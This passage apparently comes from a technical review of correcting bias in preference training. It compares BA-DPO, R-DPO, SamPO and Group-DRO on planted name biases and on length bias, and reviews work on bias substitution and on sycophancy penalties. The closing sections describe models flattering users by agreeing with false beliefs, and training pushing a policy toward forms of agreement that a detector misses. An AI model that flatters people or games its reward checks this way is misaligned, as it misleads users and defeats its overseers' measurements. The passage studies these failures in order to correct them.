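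The reference anchor is a sensible choice if the reference policy shows the attribute at an acceptable rate, but it preserves any bias the reference already has. It also treats the whole shared preference as bias, so if longer answers really do serve users better, the policy will tend not to learn to write them.

A developer can instead state a target rate. If a policy currently shows the attribute with probability $p$ and the target is $t$, the required shift is

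$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

For example, moving a policy from 96.7% to 50% at β = 0.1 requires $c = -0.34$. The fit to the labels stays the same because the biases change by the opposite amount. A target rate works for attributes with an obvious fair rate, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but nobody knows the right rate for long answers.

The third option is to use a small set of trusted labels. If some annotators are known to have no bias towards the attribute, their $b_k$ is zero, so their choices determine the reward, and everyone else's bias follows from how their choices differ from the trusted ones. This corresponds to Shah and colleagues' tasks with known rewards. About 400 trusted labels on mixed pairs, a small number compared with a normal preference dataset, would determine the shared bias to within 0.2 with 95% confidence, if the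 quality gaps were small and the other labels had already determined everything else. The main difficulty is establishing that the trusted annotators are unbiased, and Ferrara and colleagues leave this option to future work.

### Planted preferences for names

To test BA-DPO against a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues built the Signed-UltraFeedback dataset. They took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and signed most of the responses with names that previous research had classified as typical of women or men, and of black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then labelled the pairs. On average they gave women's names and black-coded names a bonus of about 1.0 each, though a third of the annotators had a slight bias against black-coded names.

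The table shows the probability that each policy assigns to women's names and to black-coded names when it signs an answer. The pooled version of BA-DPO has one bias parameter per attribute, and the individual version has a shared mean plus a deviation for each annotator. Group-DRO, a method for handling disagreement, gives more weight to the group of annotators that the policy currently fits worst.

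| Method | Women's names, Qwen 0.5B | Black-coded names, Qwen 0.5B | Women's names, Llama 8B | Black-coded names, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| BA-DPO, individual | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Group-DRO | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, without lowering an AI judge's scores once the signatures were removed. Group-DRO removed only 4 to 18%, because reweighting groups does little to reduce a bias that most groups share.

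This test favours BA-DPO because the simulated annotators chose according to the exact formula it assumes. The individual deviations correlated at 0.95 or above with the simulated biases, but they hardly changed the policy. A policy receives only the prompt, with no information about who will judge the answer, so it can learn the bias that annotators share but not their individual biases. The deviations are more useful for identifying unusually biased annotators.

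The correction was weaker in two further runs. In the first, Ferrara and colleagues declared only the preference for women's names, and BA-DPO removed 28% of that bias and almost none of the undeclared one. In the second, they made the policy learn four times faster. The estimated bias for women's names barely changed, but the share of bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for those names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names. The policy had absorbed part of the bias before the bias parameter could adjust, which is a weakness of relying on the starting point to fix $c$.

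Another experiment tested a target rate on DPO policies that had already learned the bias. The policies were trained on their own answers, each signed with two different names, using a fixed offset in the loss and no annotators. The calculated offset lowered the rate for women's names only to 74%. A larger, calibrated offset brought the average rates to 50% for women's names and 47% for Black-coded names.

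Those figures are probabilities over a list of 89 names, and the signatures the policy wrote were less balanced. In one run with a 50% target, 69% of the signatures had a black woman's name. The sampling settings discard unlikely words, which favours names that begin with the same few word fragments. A developer who sets a target should therefore check whether the generated text meets it.

### Length preferences of real annotators

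MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that record which annotator gave each label. It has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of its 227 annotators. Ferrara and colleagues dropped ties and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The long response won 73% of the comparisons that had one.

They compared BA-DPO with two methods designed specifically for length. The first is R-DPO, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived by subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the KL-regularised objective. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the loss becomes

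$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The extra term in R-DPO has the same position as the bias term in BA-DPO. Park and colleagues present it as a limit on the policy, and Ferrara and colleagues present theirs as a fact about annotators, but the two terms are mathematically the same. The practical difference is that the developer of an R-DPO policy chooses $\alpha$ in advance. With $\alpha = 0.005$, an extra 100 tokens counts as a bonus of 0.5.

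In Park and colleagues' experiments, chosen responses in Anthropic's HH data were only about 5% longer than rejected ones, yet DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Raising β to 0.5, which strengthens the global KL penalty, shortened the answers. R-DPO, which adds a term that penalizes length directly, reached the same length with a smaller β, and its win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on summaries.

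The other method is SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute part of DPO's verbosity to the way it adds up log-ratios over tokens. If one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, SamPO randomly selects 100 tokens from the longer one so that both sums cover 100 tokens. This removes an imbalance in the algorithm but leaves the annotators' own preference for length in the labels.

The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the held-out gap, in percentage points.

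| Method | Length, Qwen 0.5B | Gap, Qwen 0.5B | Length, Llama 8B | Gap, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, individual | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added. Some of that added length may have been useful, so BA-DPO did not necessarily leave half of the bias. The held-out gap is meant to help judge how much bias remains. It is the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on held-out labels where the responses differ in the attribute, minus its accuracy where they do not. A policy that has learned the annotators' bias predicts their choices unusually well when the attribute differs, so a large positive gap is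 a sign of bias.

An unbiased reward can produce a negative gap, although Ferrara and colleagues treat zero as the ideal and interpret R-DPO's negative gap as overcorrection. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ in quality by 1, annotators have a bias of 1, and the better response is the longer one half the time. An unbiased reward would then predict 73% of labels on ordinary pairs and 69% on mixed ones, a gap of −4 points, which is about what R-DPO scored.

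The accuracies behind the gap give better evidence of overcorrection. In a related set of runs with the Qwen model, R-DPO agreed with only 46.9% of labels on pairs that differed in length, so it must have favoured the shorter response more often than not. In the same runs, the pooled version of BA-DPO matched 52.6% of labels when length differed and 51.6% when it did not. It had lost most of the length bias, but its implicit reward predicted the annotators' other preferences barely better than chance. DPO's accuracy on pairs of similar length was similarly low, at 52.1%.

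How BA-DPO represents the biases also affects the result. With a separate parameter for each annotator and no shared mean, it removed only 17% of the added length, and assigning labels to annotators at random made almost no difference. Each parameter is fitted to only one person's labels, so the estimated average bias rises too slowly during a short run. A single pooled parameter removed bias from the policy about as well as the individual version, and it does not require annotators' identities.

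### Pressure that moves to another attribute

Correcting a bias toward one attribute can worsen the bias toward another. When Ferrara and colleagues raised R-DPO's $\alpha$ to 0.02, the Qwen model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference's length, but the share containing Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO. Annotators in MultiPref favour Markdown about as strongly as length, so once length was heavily penalised, using Markdown became a more rewarding way to match their preferences than writing longer answers.

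BA-DPO can correct for formatting bias if the developer declares formatting as an attribute. The Qwen model's held-out gap for formatting was 6.6 points with DPO, −3.9 with R-DPO, 5.3 with SamPO, and 0.4 or less with BA-DPO. The comparison is uneven because Ferrara and colleagues retrained BA-DPO for formatting but only re-tested the R-DPO and SamPO policies they had trained for length. It therefore doesn't show whether BA-DPO would also shift pressure to formatting if length were the only declared attribute.

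Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) found a more worrying shift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a public reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As the penalty grew, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the harm.

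Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to pressure shifting from length to confidence, since hedging takes more words. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have considered the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably detect when a correction replaces one bias with another, even if the score uses the true reward. Their proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the test data, reward model and correction fixed. One trained policy then improves, while another swaps one bias for another and gets worse, although every test score is identical. The remedy is to measure several attributes of the trained policy's outputs, preferably with at least two reference policies. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they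 reviewed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy that changes the reward instead of the model of the annotator. It builds on their result that training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false belief by $m_a/m_c$, the ratio of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ for agreeing answers to that for corrections. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides these odds by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. The penalty that exactly cancels an increase is therefore

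$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_a}{m_c}\right\}$$

If training would not have increased agreement, the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have reached, among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference does. This is because the penalty changes only the balance between answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it. Within each group, every answer keeps its probability relative to the others, so the policy retains whatever else it learned from the reward about good answers.

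This makes it the smallest correction that prevents an increase in sycophancy, which is a weaker goal than removing the bias. In the earlier example, the reference agrees 20% of the time and a bonus of 1.0 puts agreeing answers ahead by 0.5. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which returns agreement to 20%. Unbiased labels would have reduced agreement below 20%, and matching that would take a penalty of 1.0, equal to the bonus. If the bias only slows a fall in agreement, the formula does not correct it.

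Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average agreement at the reference's level, but agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement and a way to identify which prompts contain a false belief. The detector could be a language model judge or a small classifier trained on the policy's internal activations. Agreement is often implicit, for instance when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side, and training will tend to push the policy toward forms of agreement that the detector misses.

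Suppose the detector in the example misses one agreeing answer in ten, and the penalty is still 0.5. At β = 0.5, agreement rises only from 20% to 23%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 80%, and the detector misses nearly all of the agreeing answers. An imperfect detector may therefore be good enough for light optimisation but not for strong optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a policy with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling, so the general approach can work. That experiment did not test whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty, which would be the main reason to prefer it.
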